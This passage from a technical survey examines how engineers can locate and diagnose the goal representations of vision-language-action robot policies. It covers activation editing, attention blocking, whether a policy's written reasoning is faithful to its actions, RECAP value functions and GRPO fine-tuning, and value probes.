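Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, changed which task a robot performed by editing OpenVLA's activations in LIBERO-Goal. For each pair of tasks, they calculated the average difference between the two instructions' activations at the instruction tokens in layer 8, using episodes separate from the test trials. When they added this difference while the robot worked on one task, the robot carried out the other in 12 of 18 trials.

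On the three tests for a separable goal, the edit shows redirection and fair competence, but transfer is untested because all the trials took place in the same scene. A similar edit by Grant and colleagues had barely worked on OpenVLA-OFT. The newer result makes that failure weaker evidence against an editable goal in OpenVLA-OFT, but it doesn't settle the question because the two policies generate actions differently.

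Srivastava and Aqlan also found a clear case in which a probe could read information that the robot did not use. They gave OpenVLA prohibitions such as "do not put the bowl on the stove". At layer 4, a linear probe perfectly distinguished "not" from harmless insertions of the same length. Yet the robot performed the forbidden task in 95 of 120 trials and stalled in the other 25. A second probe, trained to read which task the robot would perform, gave similar readings with and without "not". An engineer with only the first probe might have concluded that OpenVLA understands prohibitions.

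Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Trace*, tested use differently, by blocking attention between groups of tokens. They did not replace the goal with a new one, so their results show which attention routes the policy needs but not what it would take to redirect it. The table gives success rates in percent, over 200 episodes per suite.

| Policy | Blocked attention | Long | Goal | Spatial | Object |
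|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | None | 93.5 | 96.0 | 98.5 | 99.5 |
| π0.5 | Between text and images | 0.0 | 11.5 | 77.0 | 71.5 |
| π0.5 | From actions to text | 39.0 | 96.5 | 99.0 | 98.0 |
| π0.5 | Between text and images, and from actions to text | 71.5 | 10.5 | 70.5 | 46.0 |
| π0.5 | From actions to images | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenVLA | None | 58.0 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 74.0 |
| OpenVLA | From actions to text | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
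| OpenVLA | From actions to images | 1.0 | 16.0 | 44.0 | 32.5 |

On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 chose the right task almost every time when its action expert could not read the text, but did little better than chance when text and images could not exchange information. The image tokens must therefore already carry the instruction when the action expert reads them. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the object's name guides the arm through the image. The LIBERO-Goal figures suggest a different reading from that of Shi and colleagues, who conclude that π0.5 depends mainly on a visual route and that this limits the role of language.

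OpenVLA's zeros need similar care, because blocking its text tokens removes visual information as well as the words. The text tokens come after the image patches and can attend to them, so they also carry information about the image.

A blocked network can also fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. On LIBERO-Long, π0.5 succeeded in 39.0% of trials with one route blocked and in none with the other blocked, but in 71.5% with both blocked. If missing information alone caused these failures, blocking both routes should not have raised the success rate. Blocking a single route probably puts the network into a state it never encountered in training.

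### Tools made for language models

Most of these methods come from research on language models. *The Hitchhiker’s Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* warns that they rely on convenient properties of that architecture. A VLA lacks between two and six of these properties, depending on its design, and the methods can then produce plausible numbers that don't mean what they would in a language model.

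A single matrix converts activations into words in OpenVLA and π0-FAST, which generate actions with the vocabulary of a language model. Häon and colleagues used such a matrix to find vectors for "fast" and "up". π0.5's action expert outputs continuous movements, so it has no vocabulary to convert its activations into. If its activations were the right size, applying the backbone's matrix to them would produce a list of words, but there would be no reason to trust the list.

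Wulff and Cangelosi cite evidence that averaging activations over tokens can destroy information the action depends on, even when an SAE reconstructs the averaged activations well. If each image patch's activations encode only which object the patch shows, swapping the soup and the ketchup leaves the average unchanged, although the arm has to go to the other side. Molinari and colleagues and Buurmeijer and colleagues both averaged over tokens, so a failed probe in such a study would not show that the policy lacks the information.

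Language-model tools also tend to be designed for output produced in one pass through the network, but OpenVLA uses a separate pass for each token of an action. When Srivastava and Aqlan replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt in layer 16, the first number of the action moved 95% of the way to the other task's value, but the next five changed by at most 4%. The later action tokens could still attend to the original instruction. Across 158 trials, edits of this kind and fixed vectors added at layers 12 to 20 never redirected the robot. When they instead replaced the activations at every action token in layer 24, the robot switched tasks in 15 of 18 trials. An engineer who had tried only the simpler edits in the earlier layers could easily have concluded that OpenVLA has no goal to change.

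## Language subtasks and written reasoning between instruction and action

Many robot systems now generate readable text between the user's instruction and the movement. If this text stated the policy's goal, an engineer would have less need to search the policy's activations for it. But the text helps with diagnosis only if it determines what the robot does, and experiments on this have given mixed results.

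### One task in three designs

Suppose a user asks a robot to clear the breakfast table. The milk belongs in the fridge and the bowl in the sink.

In one design, a separate planner directs a VLA, much as SayCan chose among trained skills. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes Google's latest planner of this kind. It processes live video and passes each step of the task to a VLA, which the developer registers as a tool. ER 2 might call the VLA with "put the milk in the fridge" and then "put the bowl in the sink". If ER 2 chose the wrong place for the milk, the engineer would find "put the milk in the sink" in the log of calls.

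ER 2 also determines when each step is finished, and its estimate of progress can be wrong. In Google's own tests, it sorted video frames into five levels of progress with 57.4% accuracy and found the moment of a key event with 91.3% accuracy. If ER 2 moves on to the bowl while the milk is still on the counter, the log shows that it made the second call too early.

Google also tested ER 2 with a remote human operator in place of a VLA. An engineer could make the same substitution to locate a fault. If the operator carries out each call exactly and still leaves the milk in the sink, the planner is at fault.

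In π0.5, a single system chooses each subtask and carries it out. Its first subtask here might be "pick up the milk". (π0.7 can add a picture of the intended result.) A wrong goal would appear in the subtask before the arm moves. The engineer can overwrite the subtask, but retraining the system to choose better ones may also change how it moves, because both abilities rely on the same backbone.

The third design, embodied chain-of-thought, goes back to a 2024 paper by Zawalski and colleagues. Before it acts, the policy writes a longer passage about the plan, the objects and the next motion. DeepThinkVLA (Yin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) writes a new passage before each set of ten actions. At the breakfast table, it might write, "The milk (left) is next to the bowl (centre). Pick up the milk and move it to the fridge." A misperception would appear in the first sentence and a wrong goal in the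 second. If the policy acts on what it writes, these passages seem to provide the record of perceptions and goals that a plain VLA lacks.

### Rewriting the text

The most direct test is to change the text and see whether the robot's behaviour changes with it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zawalski and colleagues raised success on their hardest tasks from 32% to 80% by rewriting the policy's text in line with a person's feedback. Trinh and colleagues found that when DeepThinkVLA had a wrong instruction in LIBERO-Goal, supplying the reasoning text for the right task recovered 47.8 percentage points of success but left it 38.0 points below normal. That is just over half of the loss, so the wrong instruction probably still affected the movement by a route that bypasses the text.

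Yin and colleagues kept the instruction correct and changed only the text that DeepThinkVLA used to generate its actions. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Text used for the actions | Object | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own reasoning | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 94.2 |
| Placeholders | 99.0 | 97.2 | 96.0 | 93.6 |
| Random text | 97.8 | 94.4 | 60.2 | 87.8 |

Replacing the text with placeholders made almost no difference, so the policy can work without it. Random text, however, lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by more than a third, so the policy does not ignore the text. Yin and colleagues suggest that the policy uses coherent text when it is available and otherwise relies on visual habits. On LIBERO-Goal, it must also rely on the instruction when coherent text is missing, because the scene does not identify the task.

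The information bound used earlier for instructions helps to explain why the text is dispensable. DeepThinkVLA always writes the most probable next word, so its text $z$ is a fixed function of the image $v$ and the instruction $\ell$. Therefore

$$I(a;z\mid v,\ell)\le H(z\mid v,\ell)=0.$$

The policy could work out everything in the text again from its inputs. Writing the text may make the computation easier, but a policy that ignored it could in principle act just as well. During training, the text did contain some extra information, because the model that annotated the demonstrations also saw later images. This may be why the policy learned to use the text.

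Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, corrected the text while the policy was generating it. They trained a second model to predict from a partial passage whether the finished one would be correct. When it predicted an error, it shifted the policy towards better words. As judged by a separate model, Claude Opus 5, the intervention raised the accuracy of DeepThinkVLA's statements about whether the gripper held an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, and of its statements about the next action from 68.8% to 85.9%. Yet the policy's success rate hardly changed over 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes.

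In one episode, DeepThinkVLA wrote that the arm was already grasping the cream cheese when the arm was still approaching it. When Karnik and colleagues corrected the statement, the planned movement stayed nearly the same, so the false statement did not determine the movement. An engineer who read the statement without this test would probably have diagnosed a false belief.

These results are compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues, in whose test the text was the only input that identified the right task. In the cream cheese episode, the instruction already identified the task and the cameras showed the gripper, so a correct sentence added little. Karnik and colleagues also cite earlier tests in which DeepThinkVLA's actions depended on the object names in its text but not on spatial terms or the order of steps. An engineer might therefore learn something from the object names in DeepThinkVLA's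 text, but should not rely on its description of what the gripper is doing.

The same correction method worked better on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy. The share of correct passages rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and collisions fell by 30.4% in a set of difficult scenes. At one junction, the policy was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow but planned to accelerate because the light for traffic going straight was green. With corrected text, it slowed towards a stop. Whether the text controls the movement thus depends on the policy, and an engineer has to test this before using the text to explain a failure.

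### Useful reasoning and faithful reasoning

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the policy chose its action. A policy could drive better after training on written explanations and still choose its path without using them.

Their ideal of faithfulness is strict. The driving policy they train writes a description of the scene ($z_1$), a justification ($z_2$) and a manoeuvre ($z_3$) before it outputs a path $a$. If it were fully faithful, each step would depend only on the one before:

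$$\pi(a,z\mid o)=p(z_1\mid o)\,p(z_2\mid z_1)\,p(z_3\mid z_2)\,p(a\mid z_3).$$

The camera image $o$ could then influence the path only through the text. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", the car would have to turn right, whatever the image showed. A robot arm could hardly work this way, because "pick up the milk" does not give the millimetre-level positions it needs for a grasp. We could still diagnose a wrong goal if the text determined the target and the image guided the movement towards it.

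Foutter and colleagues consider the strict version impractical to train for directly, so they check whether the steps are consistent. Their model, Pinocchio, checks five links, such as whether the justification follows from the scene and whether the path carries out the manoeuvre. They then used the results as part of the training reward. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, all five links were consistent in 61.4% of the resulting policy's responses, compared with 43.4% for a policy trained only to reduce path error. The resulting policy's path error was about 4% higher than the other policy's.

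Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not prove it. The policy could compute a path directly from the image and write a matching explanation.

They then used an image model to add a hazard to 66 driving scenes, such as a fire, an oncoming vehicle or a falling cyclist, that should change both the explanation and the path. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each one responded appropriately. The last column counts only cases in which the text recognised the hazard and correctly linked the response to it.

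| Policy | Text responded | Path responded | Both, correctly linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2 | 31.8 | 7.6 |
| Trained to match expert reasoning | 9.1 | 21.2 | 4.5 |
| Trained only on path error | 16.7 | 24.2 | 4.5 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 4.6 |

Foutter and colleagues describe the top result as 1.6 times that of Alpamayo. But if each scene counts once, the percentages correspond to 5 scenes out of 66 and 3 out of 65, too few to show a reliable difference. Comparing the planned paths with the text is more informative. The policy trained with Pinocchio planned a suitable path in 31.8% of scenes, but in about three quarters of these its text did not properly account for the response. The reverse also happened in the scene with the painted cyclist, where the policy trained only on path error produced text saying it should slow down and then planned to speed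 up.

These tests cannot establish whether the text affected the path. The researchers changed the image and not the text, so an explanation and path that match could both have come from the image. The artificial images were also unfamiliar to every policy, so Foutter and colleagues treat the scores as a rough signal and not as a measure of driving ability.

### When written reasoning improves performance

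Yin and colleagues propose two conditions for written reasoning to help a robot. The first is that the policy generate text and actions in different ways. π0-FAST averaged 85.5% success on LIBERO. When the researchers trained it to write reasoning and actions in one stream, token by token, its success fell to 81.3% and it took four times as long. DeepThinkVLA writes the same kind of reasoning token by token, but then generates all the values for ten actions at once. It scored 92.7% without reasoning and 96.8% with it.

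The second condition is that the text should be causally linked to success. Yin and colleagues try to create this link with reinforcement learning that rewards the policy for completing the task. They tested for it by limiting the movement of the arm's joints, so that the robot had to reach the same subgoals with different movements. Before reinforcement learning, this limit lowered DeepThinkVLA's success by 32.0 points, about as much as it lowered that of π0-FAST without reasoning (31.6 points). After reinforcement learning, the drop was only 24.4 points. They conclude that the text written before reinforcement learning had only imitated the style of the annotations.

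Their other results fit this conclusion poorly. Under the joint limits, replacing the text with placeholders lowered the policy's score by 4.3 points before reinforcement learning (from 64.8% to 60.5%) and by 3.8 points after it (from 72.6% to 68.8%). Reinforcement learning seems to have made the whole policy more robust without making it depend more on the text. On LIBERO-Goal, random text also hurt the policy without reinforcement learning, so that policy's text already affected its actions.

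Most of the benefit of written reasoning seems to come from training on it rather than generating it during the task. After reinforcement learning, DeepThinkVLA scored 97.0% on LIBERO with its own reasoning text and 96.5% when placeholders replaced that text. A version that had never trained on reasoning scored 93.8%.

*Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reaches a similar view with far more data, about 979,000 robot recordings. In a smaller comparison, a policy wrote one kind of text at a time. Its success rate on VLABench, a demanding simulated benchmark, was 19.0% without text. Writing the goal lowered the rate by 1.2 percentage points and writing the subtask lowered it by 0.6, while describing the next movement raised it by 4.1. Writing all the kinds of text together raised it by 8.2. The goal and subtask text, which would be the most useful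 to an engineer trying to identify the policy's goal, therefore did not help the policy when written alone.

The best policy in the study, ERVLA, learns from reasoning text but normally writes none while acting. Training randomly omits the text, so the policy learns to act with or without it. ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of LIBERO-Plus trials, compared with 70.8% for a version trained without reasoning. An engineer could turn the text back on after a failure, but the policy would then be running in a different mode, so the text might not explain the original failure.

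### The right word and the wrong object

A policy may write "pick up the soup", as the user asked, and then move the arm to take the cream cheese. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this failure with a version of π0 trained to write its plan, what it has completed and what it must do next. On the ten long LIBERO tasks in its training data, the policy's text was always correct, and most failures arose when it turned the text into movement.

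The correct text shows that the policy did not choose the wrong subtask, and that the part that writes the plan did not misunderstand the user's request. The fault came after the text, but several causes remain possible. The network may have mistaken the cream cheese for the soup when it generated the movement, even if it had identified both correctly when it wrote the plan. It may have reached for the soup, lacked the skill to grip it, and caught the cream cheese instead. Or the scene may have triggered a practised routine that ends with the cream cheese.

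As with the two cups, an engineer can narrow down the cause by changing the text, here to "pick up the cream cheese". If the arm now takes the soup, the policy has probably swapped the two objects or their names. If it takes the cream cheese again, a routine or a missing skill becomes more likely, and a trial with only the soup can distinguish between them.

Wu and colleagues' method, SEAL, prevents some of these failures without identifying the cause. Each time the policy writes a new subtask, SEAL generates up to ten action sequences and runs them in copies of the simulator. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, checks whether the predicted final image matches the written subtask. The robot executes the first sequence that passes this check.

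If each attempt has a probability $q$ of fetching the soup, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $K$ attempts fetches it is

$$P=1-(1-q)^K.$$

With ten attempts, this chance is about 89% if $q=0.2$ but only about 10% if $q=0.01$. SEAL can therefore help a policy much more when it sometimes makes the right movement than when it almost never does.

The discarded attempts could also help an engineer. If two of ten attempts pick up the soup, the policy can find and grip it in this scene but does so inconsistently. If all ten go to the cream cheese, either misperception or a strong routine could be the cause. If several reach the soup and drop it, the policy lacks skill.

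SEAL succeeded in 94–97% of the practised tasks. Wu and colleagues report gains of up to 15% over earlier methods on new combinations of familiar steps. SEAL succeeded in only 45% of trials with changed camera views and backgrounds, although this was over 17% better than the next-best method. Wu and colleagues ran all these tests in simulation, where a copy of the simulator predicts outcomes almost perfectly. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings. An error in that prediction, or in GPT-4o's judgement, could make SEAL reject a good movement or accept a bad one.

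### A readable step between two opaque ones

The case for these designs is that an engineer can correct the text and rerun the task, as in a modular system, to find out whether the part that writes the text or the part that acts on it needs repair. This takes minutes and requires no access to activations. The result also helps the engineer choose training data, since a planner that sends milk to the sink needs different examples from a VLA that cannot open the fridge.

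A line of text can also come close to meeting the definition of a separable goal. Trinh and colleagues' partial recovery suggests that changing the text can redirect the robot while preserving its skills, although they tested only one scene. Wu and colleagues' results on new combinations of steps give some evidence of transfer, because the policy could often carry out familiar subtasks within an unfamiliar task.

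However, the text may only divide one opaque network into two opaque parts. When ER 2 outputs "put the milk in the sink", it may have misidentified the carton as a dirty cup, represented the fridge as full or learned a poor rule about where milk belongs. If the fault comes after the text, the engineer still has to test the VLA for misperception, missing skill and habit.

Dividing a task into smaller steps leaves fewer choices of goal to the VLA. Given "put the milk away", the VLA must choose a place, but given "put the milk on the top shelf of the fridge", it has little to decide except how to move. If the VLA follows such detailed subtasks reliably, the planner makes most choices of goal, and an engineer can read them. But a VLA that goes to the object it was trained with, whatever the instruction, will do the same when the instruction comes from a planner.

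## Reinforcement-learning fine-tuning and the learned value function

Reinforcement learning adds an explicit reward, which behaviour cloning lacks. A person or program scores the robot's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Some methods also train a value function, a network that estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. This network looks like the readable goal that a plain VLA lacks, because an engineer could show it pictures of soup in the basket and ketchup in the basket and see which gets the higher estimate.

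### How RECAP turns outcomes into labels

RECAP is the method behind $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a policy that Physical Intelligence presented in November 2025. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi_{0.6}^*$*, start with the reward. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and the reward at step $t$ follows from that:

$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{at the last step of a success}\\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the last step of a failure}\\ -1 & \text{at every other step}\end{cases}$$

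The return $R_t$ is the sum of the rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode. In a successful episode it is minus the number of steps left, and in a failed one the large constant $C_{\text{fail}}$ makes it very low. The formula is the same for every task, so the target affects the return only through the rater's judgment of success or failure. If the arm delivers soup instead of ketchup and the rater marks a success, training will reinforce fetching soup. The engineer can find that error by checking the ratings.

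Next comes the value function. It starts as a pretrained vision-language model with 670 million parameters, and it receives the same images and language as the policy. RECAP scales the returns for each task to between −1 and 0, divides this range into 201 bins and trains the network to predict the right bin by minimizing the cross-entropy $H$:

$$\min_\phi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t H\big(R^B_t,\;p_\phi(V\mid o_t,\ell)\big)\Big].$$

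Here $R^B_t$ is the bin that contains the return, $o_t$ is the observation and $\ell$ is the instruction. The value $V(o_t,\ell)$ is the average of the bin values, weighted by their predicted probabilities.

The advantage of an action measures how much better things went than the value function expected:

$$A_t=\sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'}+V(o_{t+N},\ell)-V(o_t,\ell).$$

When RECAP fine-tunes the policy on a task, it computes each advantage $A_t$ using a lookahead of $N=50$ steps. It then reduces the advantage to a label, positive if $A_t$ exceeds a threshold $\epsilon_\ell$ and negative otherwise. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the latest attempts is positive. Actions from human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that operators make good corrections.

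The policy trains on all the data, good and bad, with the label $I_t$ as an extra input:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid o_t,\ell)-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid I_t,o_t,\ell)\big].$$

The constant $\alpha$ weights the second term. Instead of tuning $\alpha$, Amin and colleagues omit the label from 30% of the training examples. The label is a short text, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", and affects only the actions that the policy predicts, not the subtask that it writes. During deployment, the software always supplies the positive label, and the policy runs without the value function.

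### One episode with numbers

Suppose a robot takes six steps to put ketchup in a basket. To keep the numbers small, the table uses unscaled values, a lookahead of two steps and a threshold of 2. The values are invented.

| Step | What the robot does | Return | Value | Advantage | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reaches for the bottle | −6 | −8 | −3 | negative |
| 1 | Closes the gripper too early | −5 | −7 | −4 | negative |
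| 2 | Keeps squeezing nothing | −4 | −9 | +4 | positive |
| 3 | Reopens and grips the bottle | −3 | −9 | +6 | positive |
| 4 | Carries the bottle to the basket | −2 | −3 | +1 | negative |
| 5 | Lets go | −1 | −1 | 0 | negative |

At step 2, for instance, the robot receives a reward of −1 on each of two steps and the value rises from −9 to −3, so the advantage is −2 − 3 + 9 = +4. For the last step, the calculation stops at the end of the episode, where the value is 0.

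The empty grasp gets a positive label because the robot recovered one step later. The carry was sound but gets a negative label because it beat expectations by too little. *ALOE* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports a similar problem on a phone-assembly task, where RECAP-style advantages can credit empty grasps. An engineer who reads only the labels could therefore conclude that training rewarded empty grasps for their own sake.

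### What the robots gained

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on real robots that folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes. They compared the final policy with an earlier stage that had learned the task only from demonstrations. Successful completions per hour more than doubled for espresso and for the hardest laundry item, a button-up shirt, while failure rates roughly halved. For T-shirts and shorts, which the earlier policy rarely failed at, two rounds of practice raised completions per hour by 50%. Because the demonstrations had produced a reliable but slow policy for that task, they set the threshold so that only about 10% of the data was labeled positive. The positive label therefore probably selected mostly for speed.

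One experiment comes close to changing a goal. The earlier policy often folded an orange T-shirt with the collar facing down. The researchers then counted a fold as a success only if the collar faced up, and after two rounds of training the robot succeeded 97% of the time. They write that the training required no human corrections, although their appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the experiment. Either way, training with the new criterion changed how the robot folded the shirt and left its folding skill intact. But the change required retraining, and every trial used the same shirt from the same kind of starting position, so the experiment does not identify a variable that an engineer could edit.

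### What the label changes

If the policy learns the labels perfectly, requesting the positive one gives

$$\pi(a\mid\text{positive},o,\ell)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid o,\ell)\;\mathbf{1}[A(o,a,\ell)>\epsilon_\ell],$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the mixture of people and earlier policies that produced the data, and the last factor is 1 for actions above the threshold and 0 for the rest. The policy does not search for the action with the highest value. As *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), which uses RECAP on humanoid robots in shops, describes it, the policy learns to "preferentially imitate" the positive actions.

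Suppose users ask for ketchup, and the arm fetches ketchup in 20% of its practice attempts and soup in the rest. If only the ketchup movements get positive labels, the new policy should fetch ketchup nearly every time. If the arm always fetches soup, as OpenVLA-OFT nearly always did in Fang and colleagues' trials, the data contain no movement towards the ketchup. A threshold set by the 40% rule would still mark some soup movements as positive. A human correction could supply the missing ketchup movement.

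Even when the data contain good and bad actions, the policy may respond only weakly to the label. In *VLA Adaptation with Real and Simulated Data*, Kripner and Straka (2026) trained π0.5 in simulation to move a chess king between named squares, using RECAP-style labels. It succeeded in 30% of trials with the positive label, 26% with no label and 24% with the negative label. The label had some effect, but the policy did no better than one trained by behaviour cloning alone. Kripner and Straka left out RECAP's pretraining with labels and its human corrections, so their result does not contradict Amin and colleagues' gains.

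*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (Zhou and Levine, 2026) reports a similar weakness in policies that receive the advantage as a number. Across 20 simulated tasks, changing the requested advantage from a low to a high value altered the actions less than half as much as changing the random starting noise. These policies were not VLAs, and a two-valued label may be easier to learn than a number. Still, an engineer who finds "Advantage: positive" in the input cannot assume that the label controls the robot's movement.

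The label is a poor candidate for a separable goal because it is used to get better behaviour on a task that the instruction has to specify. In the chess experiment, the instruction included the target square regardless of which label the policy received.

### Training without a value function

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) needs no value function. The robot makes several attempts from the same starting state, and the method compares their rewards. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026), which applies GRPO to OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, gives the advantage of attempt $i$ as

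$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu(r)}{\sigma(r)+\epsilon},$$

where $\mu(r)$ and $\sigma(r)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose two of eight attempts fetch the ketchup and earn 1, while six fetch the soup and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely and the others less likely.

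*Temporal GRPO* (2026) points out that the usual version of GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. In a successful attempt, closing the gripper on nothing counts as much as the grasp that followed. *TGRPO* also compares rewards at each step, which helps only if the task gives rewards along the way. If all eight attempts fetch soup, they get the same reward and every advantage is zero. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) ranks attempts that had the same outcome to try to recover a signal from such groups.

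With GRPO, an engineer can inspect the rewards and watch the attempts, but no network scores a half-finished task. The rewards can also mislead the engineer about what the policy learned, since a vision shortcut can earn nearly full reward on LIBERO-Object. In *ExToken*, Kong, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA-OFT with GRPO on that suite, and its attempts became steadily more alike. A policy with such similar attempts would have few chances to discover that another object was available.

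### What a value function can show

With RECAP, an engineer can look for states that the value function overrates. If it overrates a state by $\delta$, the advantage formula raises the advantage of actions that lead to that state by $\delta$ and lowers the advantage of actions that start there by the same amount. Suppose the value function gave the held bottle a value of −1 instead of −3 in the ketchup episode. The advantage of the useless squeeze at step 2 would rise from +4 to +6, and that of the carry at step 4 would fall from +1 to −1. Enough errors of this kind could teach a robot to pick up bottles and then hesitate. Plotting the value over an episode would help the engineer find the cause, and Amin and colleagues show plots in which the value falls when the robot makes a mistake.

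The value function can also be wrong in less visible ways. Kripner and Straka trained a large one for several passes over the data, and it memorised the episodes, which made its labels uninformative. A value function is also an opaque network that takes images and text as input. If it rates soup in the basket highly when the user asked for ketchup, it may have confused the containers, ignored the instruction or learned from wrong ratings. The engineer has to test it in the same ways as the policy.

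Even an accurate value function does not isolate a goal, because it predicts how well the people and earlier policies that produced the data would do. A state in which a ketchup bottle lies on its side may have a low value because earlier policies could not pick the bottle up, although the user would be just as happy for the robot to fetch it from there. PlaNet kept its reward model separate from its model of the world, but RECAP's value function combines what the raters wanted, what the robot could do and how long it took. *ValueFormer* (2026) trains its value function on the stage of the task instead of the number of steps left, to reduce the dependence on time.

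A state's value also gives little information about which action the policy will choose there. *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026) gives an example from a grid game in which stepping into lava ends the episode without reward. Just before the agent stepped into the lava, the state's value was 0.760, while the value of that step was −0.007. The state's value was high because the agent could still turn away. RECAP's value averages over past behaviour instead of assuming the best action, so it would be lower if earlier policies had often stepped into the lava.

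### When the critic and the policy disagree

The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level had a value function (the critic), which guided the training of its policy (the actor). Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's output for 950 images with and without a coin. The critic gave much higher values near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

An engineer would correctly conclude from this that something other than the coin had become important. But the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, so its output would also suggest that the agent's goal was to reach the wall. The actor had instead learned to move right, and in some trials it ran straight through the wall, even though the critic's value was highest just in front of it.

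The gap between the value function and the policy could be wider in $\pi^*_{0.6}$, where the value function influences the policy only through a two-valued label on recorded actions. Amin and colleagues do not report a test that compares the value function's ratings with what the policy does. An engineer could run one by asking for ketchup in a scene where the arm usually fetches soup. If the value function rates ketchup in the basket far above soup and the arm still brings soup, the value function poorly predicts what the policy will do. The policies studied by Kripner and Straka and by Zhou and Levine made little use of the advantages they received, which gives some reason to expect such cases.

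### Value-like signals in policies trained by imitation

A policy might contain something like a value function even if it never received a reward. In May 2026, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, looked for one with linear probes. They collected 1,400 successful and failed episodes from LIBERO-Goal and gave each frame of a successful episode of length $T$ the target

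$$v_t=0.99^{\,T-1-t},$$

which rises to 1 at the end. Every frame of a failed episode got 0. The table shows how well probes on different features predicted this target, measured by $R^2$.

| Features | New episodes of familiar tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| π0.5 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| DINOv2 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| CLIP | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Random projection | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| π0 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
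| Robot's own position readings | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Share of the episode elapsed | 0.03 | 0.03 |

A probe could score well by recognising easy tasks or late frames. To control for this, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of frames from the same task and time step whose targets differed by at least 0.20. Their main π0.5 probe ranked 94.2% of 4,605 pairs correctly, and the average over ten probes was 92.2%. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%. The probes therefore detected differences in the target that task and time step could not explain.

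The probes may still be predicting success mostly from how the scene looks. DINOv2 and CLIP, general image networks that do not control robots, did nearly as well as the VLAs, and π0.5's best features came from its image encoder. At the same moment in two episodes, a plate that has moved towards its destination looks different from one that has not, so a probe can learn which image usually precedes success even if the policy assigns no value to either.

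Zhang and colleagues tested more directly whether the signal depends on the requested goal by keeping the image and replacing the instruction with one for another task. A value function for the requested task should usually score the image lower after the swap. With the main type of π0.5 feature, the image scored higher under the original instruction in only 53.7% of pairs. Scores from a second probe and from a deeper layer rose slightly on average after the swap. The probe therefore seems to detect promising scenes without reliably tracking what the user asked for.

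The researchers also used the probe to choose π0.5's actions. At each decision, π0.5 proposed 16 movements, and the simulator tried the first five actions of each. If any completed the task, the selector took the one with the highest probe score. Otherwise, it put the simulator's reward and the probe score on the same scale and added them. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | π0.5's usual choice | Random choice among 16 | Choice with the probe |
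|---|---|---|---|
| Push the plate | 26.7 | 33.7 | 44.3 |
| Wine rack | 35.7 | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| Open the middle drawer | 38.7 | 37.3 | 39.3 |

The gains over random choice on the first two tasks are unlikely to be due to chance ($p=0.003$ and $p=0.026$). But the selector also had access to the simulator's reward and to whether a movement had completed the task, so the comparison does not isolate the probe's contribution. Episodes took about twice as long with the selector as with random choice, and more than twenty times as long as with π0.5 alone.

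In effect, the researchers built a planner around π0.5, with the simulator predicting outcomes and the probe helping to score them. π0.5 could already produce better movements than the ones it usually chose. If it had already been choosing movements by the signal the probe reads, adding the selector should have helped little. The probe also transferred badly on RobotWin, another simulated benchmark, where its $R^2$ was above 0.8 for familiar tasks but below −0.7 for new ones, which is worse than always guessing the average.

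## Attributing failures from behaviour

An engineer can also sort failures by what the robot did, without examining the network's internals. People can do this from video, and vision-language models can do it for thousands of attempts. Either way, someone must first decide which movements count as signs of a wrong goal and which as signs of poor skill.

### Reaching for the right object

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned this decision into a score in *From Intention to Execution*. Their INT-ACT suite has 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. Many involve unfamiliar objects, reworded instructions or distracting objects nearby. They count the robot's intention as correct if its gripper comes within a small radius of the right object in any frame. They score grasping that object and completing the task separately. The table shows average rates in percent.

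| Policy | Correct intention | Grasped the object | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, fine-tuned | 84.5 | 54.4 | 30.4 |
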